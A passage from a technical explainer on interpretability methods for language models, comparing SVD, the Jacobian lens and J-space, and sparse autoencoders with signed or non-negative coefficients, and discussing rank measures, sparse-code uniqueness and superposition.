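The matrices have very low rank, so a few singular vectors account for most of each matrix. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, for example, has a stable rank of 1.03. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to each successive layer falls steadily with depth.

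For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the model predicts "most". Golden matched the singular vectors with the nearest words in the vocabulary. The leading output directions matched candidates for the next word, such as "most" and "one". The input directions matched variants of words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and other words with no clear connection to it. For the early layers, the words were unintelligible.

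These components describe only one input, because the frozen gates have the right values only for that input. In the example above, the same frozen gate would give −0.88 at x = −1, where the true output is −0.27. The decomposition also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. A low stable rank doesn't mean the small singular values are unimportant, since one very large singular value is enough to make the stable rank low.

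### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in July 2026, gives up exactness on any one input to get a single map for all of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it for each layer ℓ as

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

E is an average over every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like the model's training data. Because t′ can come later than t, J_ℓ includes effects on words the model might produce much later. Averaging J rather than JᵀJ keeps the effects that are consistent across contexts.

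The lens doesn't take the SVD of this matrix. It combines it with W_U, the unembedding matrix that produces the model's token scores:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

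W_U J_ℓ has one row for each token, and each row is a direction in the activation space of layer ℓ. Apart from the normalisation, the row is the average gradient of that token's score. Each component is therefore labelled with a token from the start, whereas researchers have to interpret singular vectors and SAE latents after finding them.

Two older lenses produce similar lists. The logit lens applies W_U directly to the earlier activation, as if J_ℓ were the identity matrix. The tuned lens trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. Anthropic's researchers compared all three on six sets of prompts where the model had to work out a known intermediate word. The Jacobian lens ranked that word highest on every set, and the tuned lens did worst. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the word changed the output about twice as much as removing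 either other lens's direction. The Jacobian lens still beat both when J_ℓ was averaged over only 10 prompts.

The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token, though, and the Jacobian lens was the worst, probably because training a map to predict the output captures correlations. Suppose an early entry for "spider" is always 0 or 1, and a later unit for "eight" switches on when that entry passes 0.5. A regression finds that "eight" rises one for one with "spider", so its readout includes "eight" before the model has computed it. The derivative of the switch is zero at both 0 and 1, so the Jacobian records no effect of "spider" on "eight", and its readout includes only what the activation already contains. This is an advantage for reading activations, but it is also an example of the threshold problem that affects all gradients, since replacing "spider" completely would switch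 off "eight".

### The J-space

The lens directions also form a dictionary, with W_U J_ℓ as the D in X ≈ CD. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, the researchers allow only sparse, non-negative combinations, typically of at most 25 directions, and call the set of all such combinations the J-space. The directions together usually span all d dimensions, so the J-space isn't a flat subspace. The researchers find the coefficients for an activation with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds up a good combination step by step.

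This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with many overlapping directions and a few positive coefficients, but an SAE's D is trained to reconstruct activations, whereas the J-space's D comes from the model's effect on its vocabulary. The J-space reconstructs activations very poorly. At every layer, the variance it explains beyond what the same number of random directions would explain is at most 10% of the total. A lens direction is useful if adding it improves the reconstruction more than adding a random direction would. The number of useful directions is close to zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 through most of the rest.

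But the small part that the J-space captures has a disproportionate effect. For each of many concepts, the researchers took a vector from the activation after "Tell me about" and the concept's name, and split it into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and swapped that item for another. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for equally large swaps of the remainders.

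This test somewhat favours the lens, because the lens defines directions by their effect on words and the test measures which word the model says. A test on 90 two-step questions is stronger evidence, since the swapped concept is not the answer. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainders did so in 28%. When the researchers also stopped the remainders from changing the J-space at later layers, the 28% fell to 6%. The J-space part has low variance, so SVD of activations would rank it near the bottom, and an SAE's reconstruction loss gives it little weight.

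The paper also compares the J-space with SAE latents. It passes each latent's direction through the lens and checks whether the scores concentrate on a few words. After excluding latents that only drive the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed this test at any layer. One passing latent responded to limits in phrases such as "strictly positive", and its top words were forms of "limit". The latents that failed mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. A latent could also fail because no single token names its concept, so 15% may understate how many represent ideas the model could put into words.

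Latents that aligned well with the J-space also had more influence on the next feed-forward block. The block amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. It also amplified the best-aligned latents strongly, and more than the lens directions in some of the earlier layers where the J-space is active. The researchers take this as a sign that some latents lie closer to the directions the model uses than the lens directions do. The two dictionaries complement each other because the SAE covers far more of the activation, while the lens helps pick out the latents that the model can readily express.

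### Noise and missing concepts

The lens can only identify concepts that a single token can express. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to combine, and "blackmail" may show up only as "black". Many models split numbers into digits, so a value such as 22 may have no direction of its own. Swapping lens directions for countries in factual questions gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping directions for numbers did so in none of 48 trials. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere or it represents them along directions that don't match the tokens.

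Even when a concept has a token, the average gradient of that token's score may not be the direction in which the model stores the concept. Averaging over a sample of ordinary text gives only a crude estimate of that direction, so readouts will include some false positives and miss some real concepts. The researchers also report readouts that they couldn't interpret at all, mainly but not only in early layers. Errors in a direction matter more for intervention than for reading. If a lens direction is partly wrong, removing it leaves some of the concept behind, and a stronger intervention to compensate also increases the unintended changes. The lens is best for suggesting what a model may be computing, with other methods used to check.

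The list also doesn't show how its words relate, so we can't tell from "spider", "legs" and "eight" whether the model has connected the legs to the spider. The researchers describe two extensions for longer phrases. One builds a direction for each word from the average activation just before the word would appear, and covers about 12,700 words, including some that span several tokens. This recovers "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" whole, but it sometimes gives the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

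### SVD of the averaged matrix

J_ℓ is a d × d matrix, so SVD can also find the directions in it with the most consistent effect. *An Exploration of the J-Lens* tried this on the base model Gemma-4-31B. A few directions appeared to account for nearly all the variance, but steering along them did very little. SVD measures an effect by its length in the final activation, but the model then multiplies each entry of that activation by a fixed gain before computing token scores. Some gains in this model are about 30 times smaller than others, and they shrank the effects of these directions almost to nothing.

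Including the gains and the unembedding fixed this but revealed another problem. In early layers, the leading directions slightly changed the scores of a huge number of tokens, most of which the model would never have produced. The author then measured each direction by how much it changed the scores of tokens the model was likely to choose. This search is no longer an SVD, although repeated runs from different starting points nearly always found the same directions.

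At layer 30, the strongest direction ran from business language to personal, emotional narration with British spelling. Steering the model one way made a description of an English village turn to new homes and businesses, and steering it the other way made the description turn to the manor and its lord. The second direction ran from academic and bureaucratic prose to casual speech, with some childlike phrases mixed in. The author calls the analysis only about 30% finished and found it hard to give either direction a single label. This isn't surprising, since a search for the largest overall effect favors directions that combine several properties.

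## What changes when coefficients may be negative?

The directions from the Jacobian search in Gemma-4-31B had two ends, such as business language at one end and personal narration at the other. A latent in a standard SAE has only one end, because its coefficient can't be negative. It can therefore cover only half of a line through the origin, whereas a direction with a signed coefficient can cover the whole line. Several components with non-negative coefficients together cover a cone, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes for SAE reconstructions.

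| Method | Coefficients | Meaning of a negative coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of centred activations | either sign | the activation lies on the opposite side of the average |
| K-means | a single 1, the rest zero | none |
| Standard SAE | zero or positive | none |
| J-space | zero or positive | none |
| SVD of loss gradients | either sign | a small step along the component lowers the loss |
| SVD of a Jacobian | either sign | a push the other way, with the opposite effect later |

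Sparsity doesn't require non-negative coefficients, since −3 and 3 each count as one nonzero coefficient. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders as single steps of a standard sparse optimisation. All three derivations require the added condition that no coefficient is negative.

### Opposite and unrelated properties

Suppose the activation is f for a singular noun, −f for a plural noun and zero for every other token, where f is a unit vector and the two kinds of noun are equally common. All the activations lie on one line, so SVD needs only one component, with coefficients 1, −1 and 0. An SAE with non-negative coefficients needs one latent along f and another along −f. At most one of them is active on any token, so L0 is no higher than with a signed coefficient, but the dictionary is twice as large.

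The SAE could use only one latent if its offset b were −f. Plural nouns would then need a coefficient of 0 and singular nouns a coefficient of 2, but every other token would need a coefficient of 1 to cancel the offset. Most tokens aren't nouns, so the sparsity penalty favours two latents.

Suppose f and g are perpendicular unit directions for two unrelated properties, with f for legal text and g for recipes. A quarter of tokens have the activation f, a quarter have g, and the rest have zero. After centring, the variance is 0.25 along f − g and 0.125 along f + g. PC1 therefore points along f − g, with a coefficient of 0.71 for legal text, −0.71 for recipes and 0 for all other tokens.

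This is the same pattern as for singular and plural nouns, but those are opposites, whereas law and cooking merely don't occur together. Someone who read the examples at both ends of PC1 might conclude that the component had two meanings, or invent a contrast to connect them. Unlike the noun example, this one has a second component, along f + g, that separates tokens with either property from tokens with neither. In a real model, that component would be one of thousands, and nobody would know which one to check. An SAE can instead have one latent for each property.

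This merging mainly affects common properties. If legal text and recipes each made up 1% of tokens, the two variances would be nearly equal, at 0.01 and 0.0098. Sampling noise could then easily rotate the components within their plane, and neither end of either component would have a clear meaning.

Sometimes only one end of a component represents a property. If a property is present at strength 1 in 10% of tokens and absent from the rest, its centred coefficient is 0.9 where it is present and −0.1 where it is absent. The negative end then contains only text without the property. A coefficient of zero represents the average activation rather than the property's absence.

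### Additive parts

Non-negative coefficients rule out some of the mixtures that SVD allows. For example, adding the directions "cat + car" and "cat − car" can rebuild "cat", but rebuilding "car" requires subtracting the second from the first, which non-negative coefficients don't allow. A method that can only add is therefore more likely to return parts that occur in the data.

A method that allows only non-negative coefficients doesn't have to return the smallest parts. If "cat" lies at 0 degrees and "car" at 90, directions at −10 and 100 degrees can also rebuild both with positive coefficients. Each word then needs two components instead of one, so a sparsity penalty is still necessary to favour the original pair. Components can also cancel one another if their entries have different signs. Non-negative matrix factorisation prevents this by making the components non-negative too, but SAEs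 allow components with negative entries.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, an intermediate method that keeps the coefficients in C at zero or above but lets the components in D have entries of either sign. They applied it to neurons in feed-forward blocks, whose activations are often negative in current models. Each component is a weighted group of neurons, and the method keeps only the largest weights. Multiplying the component by the block's output weights gives its direction in the residual stream.

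The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 components. In the detection test, a language model described each component from its top examples, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of components matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. The factorisation scored about as well as large published SAEs and better than SAEs with the same number of latents and training data. In steering tests with 100 components, it beat both kinds of SAE at every layer tested.

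These results support the factorisation as a method, but they don't show that non-negative coefficients were the reason for its success, because the SAEs' coefficients were non-negative too. A comparison with SVD on the same neurons would have been more informative. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA because earlier work had found it worse than SAEs at steering.

An experiment on the days of the week gives more direct evidence of additive parts. The components for the seven days shared a core group of neurons. Amplifying that group in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belonged to only one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of most other days. The model seems to represent a particular day by adding neurons specific to that day to the shared group.

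### Which way a component points

The sign of a singular vector v is arbitrary because multiplying v by a coefficient c gives the same result as multiplying −v by −c. One run may put singular nouns at the positive end and another may put plurals there, but the variance explained and the reconstruction are the same. In the singular value decomposition of a Jacobian, flipping an input direction requires flipping the output direction paired with it.

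Steering requires choosing a sign, because adding v and adding −v usually have different effects. One can choose the sign from labelled examples, as recursive feature machines do, or test both. Shafran and colleagues tested both signs of every component, including SAE latents, because some components suppress the concept in their description. With seven strengths, two signs and eight samples each, they generated 112 continuations per component and kept the best result.

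The signs of gradient coefficients can be confusing, because a positive coefficient means that adding the component v raises the loss. Suppose adding v makes "he" more likely and "she" less likely. Tokens followed by "he" then have negative coefficients, and tokens followed by "she" have positive ones. To promote the next word in the texts at the positive end, one therefore has to subtract v.

A non-negative SAE latent has a built-in orientation, since its coefficient rises as its direction becomes more prominent. Allowing negative coefficients removes this orientation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore counts two dictionaries as equivalent if they differ only in the order and signs of their components.

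### Opposed latents in ordinary SAEs

If language models have properties with two ends, standard SAEs should contain pairs of latents that point in opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs among dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They worked mainly with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

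For every pair of latents, they calculated the cosine similarity between the reading directions and between the writing directions, and multiplied the two. Two similarities of −0.95, for example, give a product of 0.90. A latent's score is its highest product with any other latent. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but they found none. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens, and scores rose with how often a latent was active. The trend also held for TopK SAEs and for GPT-2.

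These pairs don't seem to be accidents of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, far fewer dense latents appeared. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. One opposed pair also consistently reconstructed most of PC1, so a single SVD component corresponds to two SAE latents. Other dense latents were only weakly related to the leading principal components.

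Two opposite directions may not have opposite meanings, and their meanings may change from text to text. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model toward each end of such pairs and asked a second language model, the judge, which end's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that steered best, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These pairs may represent whichever topic is current, although a general property that is hard to describe could produce similar results.

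Dense latents are a small minority, so this is not evidence that a typical SAE wastes half of its dictionary on opposites.

### SAEs with signed coefficients

AbsTopK modifies TopK to keep the K readings with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. From the readings 1, −3 and 0.5, TopK with K = 1 keeps 1 and AbsTopK keeps −3. One latent can then represent both singular and plural, using opposite signs.

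Allowing negative coefficients can let in false readings. In the triangle of three features, a ReLU removes the false readings of −0.5 for the two inactive features. A signed code that kept them would produce a reconstruction 1.5 times as long as the activation. AbsTopK with K = 1 avoids this, but a signed code that relies on thresholds needs them to be above 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, with 16 times as many latents as dimensions. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. On six SAEBench tasks at eight model layers, it did best in 40 of 48 comparisons. One of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that otherwise matched.

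These comparisons favour AbsTopK in two ways. It can use both the positive and negative ends of each direction, so it has twice as many ends at the same dictionary size. Zhu and colleagues also varied JumpReLU's sparsity for the reconstruction curves by adjusting its threshold by hand. Their main setting for K was about a tenth of d, or 256 active latents for Qwen3-4B, which is far more than most SAEs use.

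A retest by Nelson and colleagues was less favourable to AbsTopK. They trained TopK and AbsTopK SAEs with the same procedure on Pythia-160M, using 4,096 latents and K = 40. AbsTopK had a higher error (0.177 compared with 0.166), but its results were more consistent between runs. After they matched the latents of two runs, the average similarity between directions was 0.87 for AbsTopK and 0.81 for TopK, and the overlap between the sets of active latents was 0.63 for AbsTopK and 0.40 for TopK.

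In synthetic data with positive and negative coefficients, AbsTopK reduced the error from 0.447 to 0.318, so signed codes help when the underlying properties are signed. The result on Pythia-160M could mean that most properties in its activations are not signed, but one layer of a small model is weak evidence for that.

The two papers also report opposite results on a test that tries to remove a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. AbsTopK beat TopK at all eight layers in Zhu and colleagues' experiments but lost in Nelson and colleagues', scoring 0.330 against TopK's 0.381. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test favours TopK because the test sets latents to zero, which has a clear meaning only in a non-negative code. This can't explain the opposite results, since Zhu and colleagues also removed latents. The training procedure or the much smaller K may be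 responsible.

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether signed coefficients would allow a dictionary half the size. Their SAE sets small readings to zero and keeps large ones of either sign. They compared 16,384 signed latents with 32,768 non-negative ones at three sites in each of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With an L0 of 64, the smaller dictionary was about as good, with the share of variance explained differing by between −0.008 and +0.022.

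But many of the non-negative latents were dead. At the feed-forward output of Pythia-1B, about 74% were dead, leaving roughly 8,600 alive, while nearly all 16,384 signed latents were alive. The signed SAE therefore had about twice as many live latents there, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allowing negative coefficients.

Wieciech and colleagues then checked whether the two ends of a latent were opposites. They sampled 150 signed latents and showed two language-model judges examples from each end, without saying which end was which. Of the 135 latents on which the judges agreed, only two had clearly opposite ends. The judges called the two ends unrelated in 64% of the latents, about the same as the 65% for ends paired at random. The rates were similar for AbsTopK latents (59%) and near-opposite pairs from non-negative SAEs (63%). The judges found both ends at least partly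 interpretable in only 36% of cases, so they may have missed some subtle contrasts, but the man–woman latent is clearly not typical.

SAE training favors putting two properties on one latent if they never occur together and their directions are roughly opposite, whatever the properties mean. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that, for two equally common properties whose directions have a cosine similarity of c ≤ 0, the best shared direction loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This loss is zero for exact opposites, a quarter for two features of the triangle, and half for perpendicular properties such as legal text and recipes.

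Pushing a signed latent to its positive and negative extremes had opposite effects on the model's next-token log-probabilities, and the two sets of changes had an average correlation of −0.83. For random directions, and for near-opposite pairs of non-negative latents, the correlation was positive. Some of this follows from calculus, since small pushes along v and −v always have opposite first-order effects. The result shows that a latent can be used to shift the model's predictions in two opposite ways even when nobody can identify what either end represents.

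### Counting both ends

Any signed component can be split into two non-negative ones without changing the reconstruction:

cv = max(c, 0)v + max(−c, 0)(−v)

At most one of the two terms is non-zero, so L0 stays the same. A comparison of SVD with a standard SAE should therefore examine the most positive and most negative examples of each singular vector separately, and give each end its own label and detection score. Ranking examples by absolute coefficient would mix legal text with recipes and make SVD look worse than it is. Looking only at the positive end would make the result depend on an arbitrary choice of sign.

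If the two ends of each singular vector are counted separately, fifty vectors give up to 100 candidates, and a fair comparison uses 100 live SAE latents. This matters most when a test reports only the best candidate, because more candidates mean more chances to find a good one by luck. Empty ends still count if the test examined them. For reconstruction, the fifty vectors still count as fifty directions.

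The alternative is to train an SAE with signed coefficients and split its latents in the same way. Both methods then have two candidates per direction, and the remaining differences come from sparsity, perpendicularity and dictionary size. The two ends of a direction still need separate labels, because being on the same direction is poor evidence that they have the same meaning.

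## How many components can each method find?

Labelling each end of a singular vector separately doubles the number of candidates but adds no directions. An n × d matrix has at most min(n, d) components, whether its rows are activations or activation gradients. This is because the number of non-zero singular values equals the number of linearly independent rows, which always equals the number of linearly independent columns. Subtracting the average row lowers the limit to min(n − 1, d), because the centred rows add up to zero.

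The Jacobian from one layer to another is a d × d matrix, as is an average of many Jacobians. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication of the Jacobian lens, contains one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so the SVD of each matrix can return at most 4,096 pairs of directions.

Parameter gradients have far longer rows than activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies a small transformer with d = 768 and about 67 million parameters. In that model, gradients from 10,000 tokens could give up to 10,000 components, so the number of examples sets the limit. But these components are directions in weight space, and they don't provide more than 768 perpendicular directions for activations.

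With sparse autoencoders and k-means, the user chooses the number of components. The Jacobian lens has one for each token in the vocabulary.

| Method | Limit | d = 512 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of 1,000 centred activations | min(n − 1, d) | 512 | 999 |
| SVD of 100,000 activations or activation gradients | min(n, d) | 512 | 4,096 |
| SVD of a layer-to-layer Jacobian | d | 512 | 4,096 |
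| SVD of 100,000 parameter gradients | n, if there are more weights than examples | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| K-means on 100,000 activations | n | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| SAE with eight latents per dimension | the user's choice | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Jacobian lens with a vocabulary of 50,000 | one per token | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The last three rows don't escape the limit on independent directions. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, write the lens direction for a token in terms of the SVD of the averaged Jacobian. If w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, its direction is

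σ₁(u₁·w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·w)v₂ + … + σ_d(u_d·w)v_d

All 50,000 directions are linear combinations of the same d singular vectors. SAE latents and k-means centroids also lie in R^d, so at most d of them are linearly independent. A dictionary with more than d components can still be useful, but only if something other than linear independence distinguishes them.

### Fitting more than d directions

In high dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular. The chance that two random unit vectors have a dot product beyond ±ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). Among k random vectors there are fewer than k²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below 1 whenever

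k ≤ exp(dε²/4)

Some set of k directions must then have no pair whose overlap exceeds the limit. For d = 512 and overlaps of up to 0.3, at least about 100,000 directions can fit. For d = 4,096 and overlaps of up to 0.2, the minimum is about 6 × 10¹⁷.

The overlaps can't all be arbitrarily small. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the Welch bound, which states that some pair among k unit directions must have an overlap of at least

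√((k − d) / (d(k − 1)))

This is 0.5 for the triangle of three features in a plane, which is exactly their overlap. It is only 0.015 for 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions. But activations are sums of several directions, and small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee that we can identify which directions went into a sum.

### When a sparse code is unique

If two different codes, each with at most K active components, give the same activation, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2K components that adds up to zero. So if no set of 2K or fewer components can cancel like this, each activation has at most one code with K or fewer active components. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, state this condition as a spark greater than 2K, where the spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set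 of components.

Nobody can compute the spark of a large dictionary in a reasonable time, but the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two components, gives a simple test. If 2K components cancel, the one with the largest coefficient has to be cancelled by its overlaps with the other 2K − 1. Those overlaps can contribute at most (2K − 1)μ times that coefficient, so cancellation is impossible when (2K − 1)μ < 1, or

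K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

With μ = 0.1, for example, K must be below 5.5, so any code with up to five active components is unique.

In the triangle, μ = 0.5 and the condition allows only one active component. With two, the code is not unique if coefficients can be negative, because v₁ + v₂ = −v₃. Wang, Quach and colleagues give a looser coherence condition, (K − 1)μ < 1, which would allow two here, but it only ensures that K components are independent, which isn't enough for uniqueness. Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out −v₃ and makes every triangle code with at most two active components unique. Codes with all three active are still not unique, because the three directions sum to zero.

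The coherence test is too strict for most real dictionaries. Even if 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions reached the Welch bound, the test would allow only 33 active latents, and many SAEs use 50 or 60. A single pair of near-duplicate latents with an overlap of 0.95 would reduce the limit to one.

The restricted isometry property is less pessimistic. It requires every sufficiently sparse combination to have nearly the same length as its list of coefficients:

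(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

Shi and colleagues explain that suitable random dictionaries satisfy this condition when d is a large enough multiple of K·log(k/K). With K = 50 active components out of k = 131,072, K·log(k/K) is about 390, and a width of d = 4,096 is about ten times as large. This makes recovery plausible at realistic sizes, though a trained dictionary isn't random.

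The guarantee also assumes an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code. A single linear map that reads out every feature accurately needs a width that grows nearly as K² instead of K. An SAE's encoder uses a linear map followed by a cut-off, and Shi and colleagues give no general width guarantee for that combination.

### Why a larger dictionary may not be a truer one

So far the dictionary has been given, but an SAE also has to learn it. Suppose activations have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every activation exactly, using at most two of the directions at a time, with positive coefficients. The same three directions rotated by any angle work equally well, and so do five or fifty evenly spaced directions. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so we cannot use it to determine the directions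 or how many there are.

Learning the same dictionary every time doesn't completely solve the problem either. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. They also prove that two SAEs end up with nearly the same dictionary and codes if their error is low, their latents occur in varied combinations, and the combinations that occur satisfy restricted isometry. The last condition is practical to measure because it covers only the combinations that occur, and checking all possible ones would take far too long.

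Nelson and colleagues tested an SAE with signed coefficients, a penalty that encourages this property and an encoder that refines its estimate in five steps. The activations had 768 entries, and the dictionary size and sparsity were the same as in their AbsTopK test. On synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions, the sets of active latents in different runs overlapped almost completely, at 0.997. On activations from Pythia-160M the overlap was only 0.375, even though this design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four they tested. They attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to optimisation. Another possible cause is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions, in which case better optimisation would not be enough.

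The user has to choose the width without knowing the number of features. As Hänni and colleagues point out, even if we assume that there are more than d features, we still don't know how many. The choice matters less with SVD, because computing one more component leaves the earlier ones unchanged. With NMF or an SAE, a different dictionary size can change every component.

Wang, Quach and colleagues tried to give SAEs a similar ordering by training them to reconstruct activations from only the first n latents, for many values of n. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the order of the latents was more consistent between runs than in designs that train with a few nested groups. The directions of the first thousand or so latents were also more consistent, but directions across the whole dictionary were less consistent. The early latents are therefore easier to trust, but the user still has to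 choose how many to keep.

### More than d components from second derivatives

The SVD of a matrix with d columns gives at most d components, but a three-way table of numbers can have more than d. The second derivatives in deep causal transcoding can therefore in principle reveal more directions than the SVD of a Jacobian. In *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition*, Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2022) prove that an algorithm can recover about d^1.5 random components from a d × d × d table, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 11,600 components for d = 512 and 262,000 for d = 4,096.

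The running time grows as d^6.05. For d = 4,096, this is about 7 × 10²¹ steps before constant factors, or 100 billion times the roughly d³ steps needed for an SVD of one Jacobian. The table has 69 billion entries.

The result also assumes that the components are random, which a model's features probably aren't. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (2024) discusses generic components, which include all but rare special arrangements. Their decomposition is unique for up to a constant fraction of d² components, but the earlier efficient algorithms the paper reviews handle only about d, with one reaching 4d/3. A unique decomposition can therefore exist that no known algorithm finds efficiently.

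### Nominal and effective rank

The limits in the table count every non-zero singular value equally. In real data, noise makes nearly all of them non-zero, so the ordinary rank is usually close to its limit and not very informative. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) prefers the stable rank for this reason. The effective rank is another alternative. It turns the singular values into shares, pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_d), and computes

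effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − p_d ln p_d)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. The values 10, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.2 and a stable rank of 1.03.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the effective rank of attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream in several models, using 10 million activations of each. It was only about 60% of d for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for the other two. For Llama 3.1 8B, where d = 4,096, these percentages correspond to roughly 2,500 and 3,700 dimensions.

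Low effective rank also affects how many SAE latents are dead. In published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, dead latents were most common where the effective rank was lowest. Wang, Ge and colleagues used SVD to find the subspace that attention outputs mostly occupy, and initialised the latents' directions within it. Together with a change of optimiser, this cut the share of dead latents in an SAE with a million latents from 87% to below 1%, which corresponds to an increase from about 130,000 live latents to more than 990,000.

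Different measures can give very different impressions of the same activations. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variability in the residual streams of six models, with d around 5,000. This can be consistent with an effective rank of 90% of d. Suppose that 30 of 4,096 components share half of the variance equally and the other 4,066 share the rest equally. The effective rank is then about 3,640, or 89% of d, while the stable rank is 60. The effective rank is high because it uses the singular values rather than their squares, which gives small components more weight.

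### Are there more features than dimensions?

Hänni and colleagues describe both the case where a model has few features and the case where it has many, without choosing between them. If a model has fewer than d features, its activations all lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions. That would be surprising for hundreds of thousands of vectors, so a small set of directions that reconstructed them all would be a good candidate for the features. This case favours SVD and NMF.

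The 30 principal components in *Functional Subspace* offer some support for it, but the prompts all asked models to learn from examples, and the analysis pooled all layers, so variation between layers could account for some of the result. Components with low variance can also be important. When Wang, Ge and colleagues restored the components of Llama's residual stream in order of variance, they needed 96.9% of them to recover over 99% of the loss in prediction quality. Models therefore seem to use nearly all their dimensions on general text, which makes it unlikely that they have far fewer than d features, though they could have exactly d.

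The superposition hypothesis is the reason to expect more than d features. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small trained networks, and Shi and colleagues describe a toy model in which superposition is strong. In the toy model, the average squared overlap between directions falls in proportion to 1/width, and this makes the loss fall at the same rate. In open language models, the measured exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. This gives some support to the hypothesis, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

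Even if models use superposition, the number of features is probably far from exponential, because a model has to compute with its features as well as store them. Shi and colleagues report a theorem that limits a network of fixed depth and precision to about d²/log d yes-or-no outputs if it must be able to compute any function in a certain family. For d = 4,096, that is around 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors. The theorem doesn't apply to every individual function, so this is only a rough guide.

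Hänni and colleagues proposed several experiments to settle the question. One was to train an SAE twice and check whether the dictionaries match. Paulo and Belrose later did this and found partial agreement, which doesn't show whether there are few features or many. Another was to train an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on all its latents except a group of fewer than d. This would suit a model that has some features active on most tokens and many rare ones in superposition. Sun and colleagues found dense latents alongside ordinary sparse ones, which is consistent with such a model.

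A large number of features would favour SAEs and other large dictionaries, but a narrow set of prompts might involve fewer than d features, so SVD could be a sensible choice for studying one task. Even then, SVD mixes features unless they are perpendicular and uncorrelated. An SAE with fewer than d latents could do better, because sparsity can help to separate features even when there are fewer than d of them.

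## How can reconstruction be compared fairly?

Reconstruction is the easiest of the three aims to measure because it needs no labels or human judgement. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. The score also depends on choices unrelated to the quality of the components, so a comparison between methods must hold those choices fixed.

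### What has to match

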